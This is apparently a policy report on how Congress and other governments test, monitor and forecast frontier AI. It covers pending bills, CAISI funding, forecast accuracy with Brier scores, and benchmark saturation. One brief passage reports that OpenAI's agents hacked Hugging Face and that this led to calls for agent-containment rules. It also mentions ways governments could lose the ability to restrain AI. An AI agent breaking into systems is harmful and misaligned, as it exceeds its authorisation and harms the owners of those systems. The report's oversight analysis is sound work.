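The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government much more access to AI models. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the largest models unless they take part. Companies would have to hand over whatever the department needed for its tests, potentially including the model's weights. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would give testers far better evidence than a voluntary scheme, but it conflicts with the administration's stated policy. Under Executive Order 14409, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

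House members have concentrated on CAISI and on developers' duties. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-sponsors the bill to revive OTA, also wrote a bill that would authorise CAISI's funding and establish it in law, a footing that UK AISI lacks. The House science committee approved the CAISI bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title deals with governing frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft as covering transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing.

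A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still waiting for a committee vote in late August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the vote in September and, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, wanted to add rules on containing AI agents. Within weeks, the incident had changed what at least one lawmaker wanted from the bill, which few scheduled reports have done.

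Any of these bills will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it by 3 January 2027. Their most likely route to passage is therefore the defence authorisation act for 2027, since Congress has passed such an act every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Basumallik and colleagues found provisions in the House and Senate drafts on adversaries' AI capabilities and on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the Pentagon create new reporting requirements for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the final text could appear within days.

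### Measurement or narrative?

| Measure | Interval | Data access | Forecast required | Publication | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures committee (law) | One report, by 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon's own | Yes, but no dates or probabilities | Unclassified part | 31 December 2027 |
| Pentagon model assessments (law) | One round, by 1 January 2028 | Systems the Pentagon uses | No | Briefings to committees | Team ends 31 December 2030 |
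| NIST money for Chinese models (law) | One year's appropriation | No new powers | No | At the executive branch's discretion | When the money runs out |
| SB 53 (California law) | Yearly review of definitions from 2027 | Developers' incident reports and risk summaries | No | Reports to the legislature | None |
| EU AI Act (law) | Yearly review of listed uses, full review every four years | Commission can demand documents and test models | No | Full reviews are public | None |
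| Executive Order 14409 | As new models appear | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No | Classified | None, but any president can revoke it |
| China AI Power Report Act (bill) | 180 days after enactment, then yearly | Voluntary, plus intelligence | Next year's chip output | Unclassified, classified annex allowed | After the fourth report |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Plan within 360 days | Compulsory | No | Plan goes to Congress | Seven years after enactment |

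The NIST funding, the executive order and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provide for measuring what models can do. The China bill does too, along with a great deal of description. Section 1533 provides for tests of how well a model suits a particular use in the department. The Futures committee's work and the Californian and European reviews can all be done through desk research.

No measure in the table combines compulsory access, a fixed interval and public results. The executive order has the quickest tests and the least publication. The Futures committee's report will be partly public, but the committee doesn't have to test anything. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its director could give the committee the order's benchmark results. Section 1535 doesn't require that, and any results the committee used might well end up in the report's classified annex.

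Only the Futures committee has to forecast AI itself, and Congress didn't require those forecasts to be in a form that anyone could check against what happens. The China bill's forecast of chip output is easy to check, but more chips don't necessarily mean better models.

### How old would the information be?

The earlier formula gives the average age of a report's evidence as P + R/2, where P is the production time and R is the interval between editions. Neither section 1535 nor the China bill limits P, so any estimate of that age has to assume a value for P.

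Suppose the Futures committee stops collecting evidence at the end of September 2026, four months before its deadline. If AI capability doubles every five months, the best systems will be about 1.7 times as capable as those in the report on the day Congress receives it. No second edition follows, so Congress will have to rely on the report at least until the committee expires 11 months later. If those 11 months are treated as R, the interval between reports, the evidence will be 4 + 11/2 = 9.5 months old on average, and at that age the best systems will be about 3.7 times as capable as those in the report. By the last day, the evidence will be 15 months old and the best systems 8 times as capable.

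Congress could improve this with little extra work, because the committee must keep meeting every three months in 2027. The defence committees could ask for a short update after each meeting. If each update took a month to produce, the average age would be 2.5 months and the factor would be about 1.4.

The China bill allows 180 days for the first report. If the agencies need six months for each edition, the values match those of the first worked example. The average age is 12 months, and if Chinese models improve at the same rate, they would on average be about 5.3 times more capable than reported.

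The same delay does much less harm to the rest of the report. If China's chip output doubled every two years, a figure 12 months old would be too low by a factor of only about 1.4. A yearly report is a reasonable way to follow factories and funding, but the models need a separate supplement every three months. The bill already tells the agencies to reuse other departments' assessments where they can, so CAISI's evaluations could fill most of that supplement as long as CAISI is free to share them.

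## Can AI progress be forecast well enough to report to a legislature?

Congress has told the Pentagon's Futures committee to forecast AI, but the law does not address how accurate technology forecasts usually are. The record of intelligence analysts provides only limited evidence, because most of their forecasts cover a year or less and concern questions with many precedents. Teams that checked old technology forecasts against what happened found hit rates from 14 percent to 89 percent, and much of that spread comes from what each team counted as a hit.

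### How often have technology forecasts come true?

The highest accuracy figures come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from sources that included a think-tank report, an Army planning project and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. The accuracy rate is 81 percent if every grade of at least 0.5 counts as a hit, and 89 percent if every forecast that pointed to a line of research still active and promising counts as one.

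This test was generous because it counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically advanced country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to grade and reworded hedged forecasts as definite ones. They also did not count technologies that appeared without anyone forecasting them, which they consider perhaps the most serious limitation of the study. It is certainly serious for a legislature, which has the most to fear from weapons that nobody forecast.

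*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter rule. Each forecast had to name a year, and the event had to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of that year. So a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that about 38 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

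The two rules can give opposite results for the same forecast. Suppose a writer in 1995 predicted a new guided shell for 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would grade the forecast entirely true. Under the 30 percent rule, the forecast would be wrong, because the shell had to be fielded between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

Kott and Perconti mostly tested forecasts of whether a technology would exist, while Fye and colleagues tested forecasts of when it would arrive. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. Lawmakers usually need the date, because they have to decide whether to act in this session or wait.

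Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, later checked larger samples. In work for the Pentagon in 2012, Mullins's team verified 1,055 forecasts out of 2,092 that were specific enough to assess, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) analysed 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects including energy, population and the economy. Trend analysis beat expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate.

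In that later study, forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than ten-year forecasts, but the 30 percent rule allows longer forecasts more years of error. It gives a 30-year forecast a window 18 years wide and a ten-year forecast a window of only six. The team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered specific enough, and the rest may well have been less accurate.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the field. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 about the rest of the century. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than 50 percent. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average grade of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects,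 such as guns and armour. Albright attributes the gap to steady trends in computing power and its cost that were already under way in 1967. AI has similar trends, which is a reason for some optimism about forecasting it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for a philanthropic foundation, is more sceptical about all of this work. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that old forecasts are hard to learn from because forecasters seldom gave probabilities and nobody recorded simple guesses to compare the forecasts with. Many forecasts were also vague. Forecasters in 1964 expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody can say whether they were right, because a machine that could pass an IQ test but do nothing else might or might not count as "high-IQ".

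### Scoring a probability

The State of AI Report, which an investment firm publishes annually, has made 59 predictions since 2018, and by its own grading 53 percent were right. That hit rate alone doesn't show how well the forecasters judged the odds. If they gave each prediction about an even chance, they judged well, but if they were 90 percent sure of each, they were badly overconfident.

The Brier score, on which the Canadian intelligence analysts did well, can settle it if forecasters state probabilities. For *N* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* (1 or 0),

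Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A survey of 421 people at the turn of 2025 supplies a small example. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers as 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the penalties were:

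- cybersecurity: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- model autonomy: (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The average squared error is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Almost two-thirds of the total comes from the 30 percent forecast, because squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

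The survey's fourth question was about persuasion, and the median forecast gave a 40 percent chance that OpenAI's rating would rise. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the forecast. The crowd's average score over all four questions would have been 0.23, better than a coin toss, if the rating had not changed, and 0.28, worse than a coin toss, if it had risen. An agency that forecasts a company's own ratings would have the same problem, because the company can drop a category before the forecast is scored.

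The score also rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so an official who changes a forecast to sound cautious or alarming should expect a worse score.

The Brier score, where lower is better, measures both calibration and how well a forecaster distinguishes events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to the three that happen and 10 percent to the others scores 0.01, and those forecasts are far more useful because they show which events are likely.

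The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament using this score from 2011 to 2015. It gave competing research teams the same questions about world affairs, then collected and scored their probabilities every day until each question closed, so teams scored better if they were right early. The baseline was the average forecast of a control group. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project's best performers became known as superforecasters.

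Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year out as four months out. IARPA's results therefore support official forecasts of up to about a year, if the agency picks its forecasters by their scores.

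### How forecasters have done on AI

The 2025 survey also collected numerical forecasts. The last column below shows the median forecast rise as a percentage of the actual rise.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of rise foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
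| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The forecasters' record is good for a year in which AI changed so much. Their FrontierMath forecasts are slightly less impressive than they look, because some forecasters knew OpenAI had announced that o3 scored 24 percent. But they also foresaw nearly all of the rise beyond 24 percent.

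The errors in these forecasts matter more to a legislature than the accurate predictions. The median forecast for hacking, the skill governments have worried about most, was much too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing alarming scores. Respondents also underestimated how much models could help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting about 2 percent when the figure was about 0.6 percent.

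The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, so they were not a random sample, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. An agency could recruit such people too, but it would have to explain to Congress why it had chosen a panel with such strong views. Those views may not have affected their accuracy much, though, since respondents who expected that milestone by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. A good record on next year's benchmarks is therefore little help to lawmakers deciding whose date for general-purpose AI to believe.

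Forecasters did much worse when they looked three years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks to humanity. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI achieved a gold-level result in July 2025. According to the institute's later review, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. The Brier scores for those forecasts are about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

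The experts did a little better, but neither group would have given a legislature useful warning. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, which work well in politics but badly in a field that is progressing faster than it has in the past. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT came out, while respondents to the 2025 survey had two more years of rapid progress to learn from. Sarma and colleagues also point out in the RAND study that months of discussion did not bring the superforecasters and the experts to agreement on the risks of AI.

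In November 2025 the institute published the first results of a new panel that repeatedly surveys experts about AI. The median member expected AI to matter about as much as a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel was deeply divided on specific milestones. A quarter of its members gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. If that proof meets the panel's terms, the squared-error penalty is 0.04 for the confident quarter and 0.49 for the doubtful quarter.

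One event isn't enough to conclude that the doubters were bad forecasters, since things with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often, but this one came 13 years before the deadline. A median would have hidden the disagreement, which was more informative here than any single number. Repeated panels like this one are probably the best available model for an official survey, because they record the spread of opinion and who changed their mind.

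### What nobody foresaw about FrontierMath

Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. When it opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after it opened.

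A forecaster in July 2025 had only one Tier 4 result and so had no trend to extend. The nearest substitute was the original FrontierMath, on which the best score rose from 2 to 40.7 percent over 2025. If the best Tier 4 score had gained the same number of percentage points each month, it would have reached 50 percent by September 2026. If the odds of solving a Tier 4 problem had grown at the same rate as on the original problems, about 34-fold in a year, the score would have reached 76 percent by then. Both projections use results from late 2025 that nobody had in July, and both are still far too low.

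The gap between 50 and 76 percent comes entirely from the choice of curve. Percentages have to flatten near 0 and 100, so a straight line will eventually mislead. Forecasting the odds or METR's time horizon instead avoids this problem, but the forecaster still has to guess the growth rate of a skill that models have barely begun to show.

A benchmark's funding can also complicate its use. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of the original FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions. Contributors learned this only on the day the company announced o3's score. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of the progress, because AI was by then producing proofs for open problems, which had no existing solutions to leak. Still, an agency that forecasts a benchmark score should know who has had access to the problems and solutions.

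After September 2026 the tier could no longer support a forecast. If a law had required five years of forecasts for it, the agency would have had nothing left to predict for almost four of those years.

### Dates for general-purpose AI

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work have moved a great deal, and they often concern different milestones.

| Who | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
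|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (large survey) | Even odds that machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | AGI, on the site's fairly easy definition | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario | AGI | About 2027 (early 2025) | About 2030 (late 2025) |

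The two survey questions sound alike, but in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues, who collected these figures in a RAND study, think the general movement towards earlier dates is a robust signal because it appears in surveys, markets and models. But they acknowledge elsewhere in the study that these sources are less independent than they look, since the people behind them read the same research and often know each other. They also cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

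The RAND authors treated Kokotajlo's move to 2030 as a healthy correction and argued that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little operationally. Within a year the forecast had moved earlier again. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in which all the authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The update's authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

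The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters to Congress because a bill that takes two years to pass would come too late for 2027 but in time for 2030. The two dates also fall in consecutive terms, the first of which begins in January 2027.

Readers will be able to score the group's forecast soon, unlike most forecasts of AGI. By January 2028, the result will favor either the author who gave 35 percent or the one who gave 65 percent. But a single result would be little evidence of how well calibrated they are. The group has also moved its dates both earlier and later in less than two years, so a legislature that had based its plans on those dates would have had to revise its plans twice.

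### Do effects follow capability?

On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon it has its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

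Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside a company, from when ordinary products use it and when it measurably changes the economy. After US factories adopted electricity, the gains took two to four decades to appear in productivity statistics. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

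Evidence on the pace of use is mixed. In an early 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed they were 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason not to rely on users' reports. Revenue growth is evidence against slow adoption. The combined revenue of the three companies in the 2025 survey grew about 4.8-fold in a year, exceeding the forecast of a panel that was already more optimistic than most. However, revenue does not show whether customers' own output has risen.

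Forecasts of AI capability are more useful to a legislature on security than on jobs. An attacker can use a new hacking skill without reorganising an office, so capability is the right thing to forecast for cyber defence. Employment and tax revenue depend on adoption, so a report on those should track how firms and workers use AI. RAND researchers rate forecasts of economic effects among the least robust signals they reviewed, along with specific dates for AGI.

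### Would a yearly report be too slow?

Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions. They want AI to be monitored more like financial markets, with several indicators updated as evidence arrives. They note that four leading companies released major models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each one briefly led the rankings. An annual report that stopped collecting evidence in mid-November would have missed all four.

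RAND's own study is a reasonable test of its argument. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which should have made the study unusually quick. The team began in October 2025, and RAND published the study in April 2026. It observed that some forecasters had pushed their dates back and that 2027 and 2030 were much the same for planning. Both observations were outdated by November 2026. RAND's argument holds up well, but the study also shows that faster drafting does not remove the time needed for review.

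The argument also holds without assuming that AGI will arrive this decade. Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months, so an annual report on AI's mathematical ability would have been badly out of date. The doubling times for software and hacking skills lead to the same conclusion.

The case for faster reports is weaker when it comes to legislative decisions, because Congress passes one defence authorisation act a year and monthly figures won't change that. Faster reports mostly help people who can act between laws, such as officials deciding whether to test a model before its release and committees that can call a hearing at short notice. Other legislators need a current figure on the day they vote, which an agency can supply on request if it keeps its measurements up to date.

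More frequent reporting of AGI forecasts could do harm. Readers who followed Kokotajlo's estimate month by month would have seen his predicted date shift three years later and then about three years earlier. Some of that movement reflects evidence and some is probably noise, but nobody can yet tell which is which because no predicted date for AGI has arrived. Measurements are worth updating every few months, but a legislature loses little by receiving long-range forecasts once a year.

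### What a legislature could use

Forecasts that extend an existing measure by three to twelve months are accurate enough to include in an official report. The agency should state a range as well as a central figure, and the 2025 survey gives a rough idea of how wide the range should be. On five benchmarks, the median forecast rise was between 57 and 127 percent of the actual rise. If an agency forecast that a score would rise from 30 to 50 percent, similar errors would put the actual score between about 46 and 65 percent. Five results are too few for a proper confidence interval, so the agency would have to adjust the range as it gathered data on its own errors.

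Each forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as last year's trend continued. Muehlhauser complained that nobody could tell whether the questions in old forecasts were easy. With a baseline, a committee can see whether the agency's experts predict better than a simple method, and can stop paying for them if they don't.

Ten forecasts a year would be too few to judge whether an agency is well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated agency that made ten forecasts at 80 percent confidence would get six or fewer right about one time in eight, which would look like failure. With 100 such forecasts, it would nearly always get between 72 and 88 right. An annual report with ten forecasts would take a decade to reach 100, while a quarterly report with 25 would take a year.

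Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend for abilities that no current test measures, and those who fell back on base rates in 2022 did poorly. An agency can only warn about such an ability and tie the warning to a description of it written in advance.

Forecasts of when general-purpose AI will arrive belong in a legislature's planning, but not as a single official estimate. RAND researchers compare them to military contingencies, which planners prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. An official date could also affect when the technology arrives. Gordon Moore said his observation about computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once companies feared falling behind it, and a government report that forecast AGI for 2027 might similarly draw money and staff toward meeting that date. Publishing several outside forecasts side by side, each with its definition of AGI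 and its past revisions, would inform members without the government endorsing one.

Under Section 1535, the Pentagon's Futures committee is free to do all of this in the report it must send Congress by 31 January. The report could include a page of 25 forecasts, each giving the probability of a particular result on an existing test by a set date. If all 25 were due for scoring by the end of 2027, Congress could check them before the committee expires.

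## How could a government build the capacity to track AI?

The Pentagon's Futures committee can publish forecasts for Congress to score only if someone keeps measuring AI. Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments monitor both AI products and AI research. Officials would test products already on sale for bias and reliability, much as NIST tests face recognition. They would follow research by counting papers, recording benchmark scores and the computing power behind new models, and judging how mature the technology is in fields such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack.

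The government would choose the questions and keep the data, while universities or companies would do some of the work under contract. Whittlestone and Clark thought this would tie the results to decisions officials had to make, and would train public servants who could advise other departments. They expected governments to use the data to check products against regulations, rank them publicly so that companies would compete to improve, direct research grants, and get early warning of new risks.

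They also predicted that without such a system, new products would surprise officials, who would respond with hurried, ill-informed laws. Part of that has come true. In 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large jump in hacking ability, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

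Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to see only what an ordinary customer could see. That made more sense when companies published how they had built their models, but in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or computing power. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined seven AI trackers and found gaps in all of them. Three published their main findings once a year. Epoch continuously updated its database of more than 500 models, but it relied on what developers chose to disclose and so missed unreleased models. A database of AI accidents relied on news reports, which cover dramatic failures more than common ones.

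The institute concluded that governments should use powers no private tracker has. Governments could make developers report in a standard form, have cloud companies report who is using large amounts of computing power, and ask to be told when a company begins a large training run.

Since then, Britain and the United States have founded testing institutes that examine some models before release, which goes further than Whittlestone and Clark proposed. Reporting has advanced less. The EU and California require some reporting, but the main US federal measures still rely on companies to report voluntarily.

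### Access to models and internal results

Testing a model shows how it does on the tester's own tasks, but not what the company's staff found, how much computing power they used, or what they plan to train next. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that developers file a report on each major training run, ideally a month before training starts, and update it during training, a month before release and after release. The report would list every evaluation with its result, and the number, type and location of the chips. A policy manager and two specialists could run the scheme.

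The authors warned that company secrets might leak, and that a company required to report worrying results has a reason to look for fewer of them. They suggested that the government promise in advance how it would use the information, perhaps with some protection from lawsuits. Requiring every developer to run a fixed list of tests would also help, since no company could then report less by testing less.

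Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary scheme. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that voluntary schemes depend on goodwill and that officials may learn most about the companies that cooperate. They cite a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office compel businesses to answer surveys. A similar power over AI developers would be the strongest form of access, but it would work only if officials knew enough to ask precise questions. Even with such a law in Britain, American companies might not have refused the White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI.

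*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, which is a reason to set up reporting early. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is worried about human extinction from AI. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so governments can watch training much more easily than use. Most of the world's AI computing power is also still in relatively few large data centres.

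Better training methods weaken this kind of monitoring. The estimates Barnett cites imply that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 10^26 operations today, California's threshold, training an equally capable one would take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about seven months at the fast rate and a little over two years at the slow one. An agency would therefore have to test smaller models too.

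Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that accept lower levels of safety, such as those that rely on lawsuits. But even a government that only wanted to forecast AI would find a register of large data centres useful, because computing power helps predict what the next models will do.

### Tests that stay useful

CAISI and the NSA keep some of their tests secret, but AI systems can still improve until they score near the maximum on a secret test. Whittlestone and Clark describe how image recognition researchers made harder versions of a standard test, using naturally misleading photographs or drawings and sculptures of the same objects. A government could track scores on the original and the harder versions together, so that it would still have a usable measure when the original became too easy.

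An agency could go further and always keep a finished replacement test in reserve. Once the best model scored above, say, 80 percent on the current test, the agency would run recent leading models on both tests and publish both sets of scores for a few months. Readers could then tell whether scores changed because of the models or because of the test, which they could not do when CAISI changed its suite between May and July 2026.

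Writing tests is the largest item in IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI, at $24.6 million a year. IFP assumes tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so staff can move to other work after building the first set. That looks too optimistic, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted 14 months. If a typical test lasted 18 months, the agency would have to replace two-thirds of its tests every year. Either the budget is too low or the agency should maintain fewer tests.

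Private tests have another weakness. A tester who sends the questions to a company's servers reveals them to the company. The agency could run the model on government machines, forbid the company by contract to keep the questions, or retire questions after a few uses. Companies will resist the first option most because it requires them to hand over the model's weights.

### Money, staff and computing power

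In fiscal year 2026, CAISI has $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million. UK AISI has £66 million a year. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

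IFP's cost estimate can be used to work out how many staff a budget would fund. IFP allows $350,000 a year for each employee, based on a salary of $195,200. It adds 10 percent for other overheads, then adds 10 percent of that total for contracts and 8 percent for computing. Each post therefore costs about $454,000 a year ($350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18).

| Budget for CAISI | Per year | Staff it would pay for |
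|---|---|---|
| Congress's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| The same with the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| Bill approved by the House science committee | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | 57 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | 185 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 220 |

The draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would give CAISI the largest amount, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer reports that lawmakers tried to include an amount closer to that in the committee's bill, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. The President's request predates the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, so it does not reflect how much officials learned from them.

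Pay is harder to fix than headcount. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the maximum that most federal employees can earn, and senior researchers five times or more. If IFP's salary figure is close to that maximum, new PhDs often receive about $390,000 and senior researchers nearly $1 million or more.

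The federation proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that an outside organisation runs under contract for one department, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It can set its own pay and let staff publish their research, which many companies restrict. The federation notes that many senior industry researchers have been looking for university posts at much lower salaries, so the freedom to publish appeals to some of them. CAISI has also recruited well despite federal pay, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

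Setting up a laboratory takes time. The Commerce Department announced its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. An AI capability that doubles every five months would grow about tenfold in that time. Expanding CAISI first and adding a laboratory later would avoid a gap in tracking during the setup, and the federation wants both the expansion and the laboratory.

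Computing power is a relatively small expense for running tests. Based on IFP's percentages, it would cost less than $6 million a year, even in the equipped version. A full attack on a simulated network costs UK AISI about $85, so ten attempts on each of five networks, for 40 models a year, would cost $170,000. Raising the computing limit tenfold, to avoid underrating the models, would bring that to $1.7 million. People cost more, because evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved the problem, guessed by brute force or met a faulty question. For research that involves training models, UK AISI has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion.

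### A classified channel and a public one

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models cross the classified hacking threshold. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that the White House's cyber and science advisers and NIST have a say in setting the threshold. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

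The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint existing contracted centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the work. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the government has a model for 30 days at most. The centres could instead examine the benchmark beforehand and review a sample of decisions afterwards.

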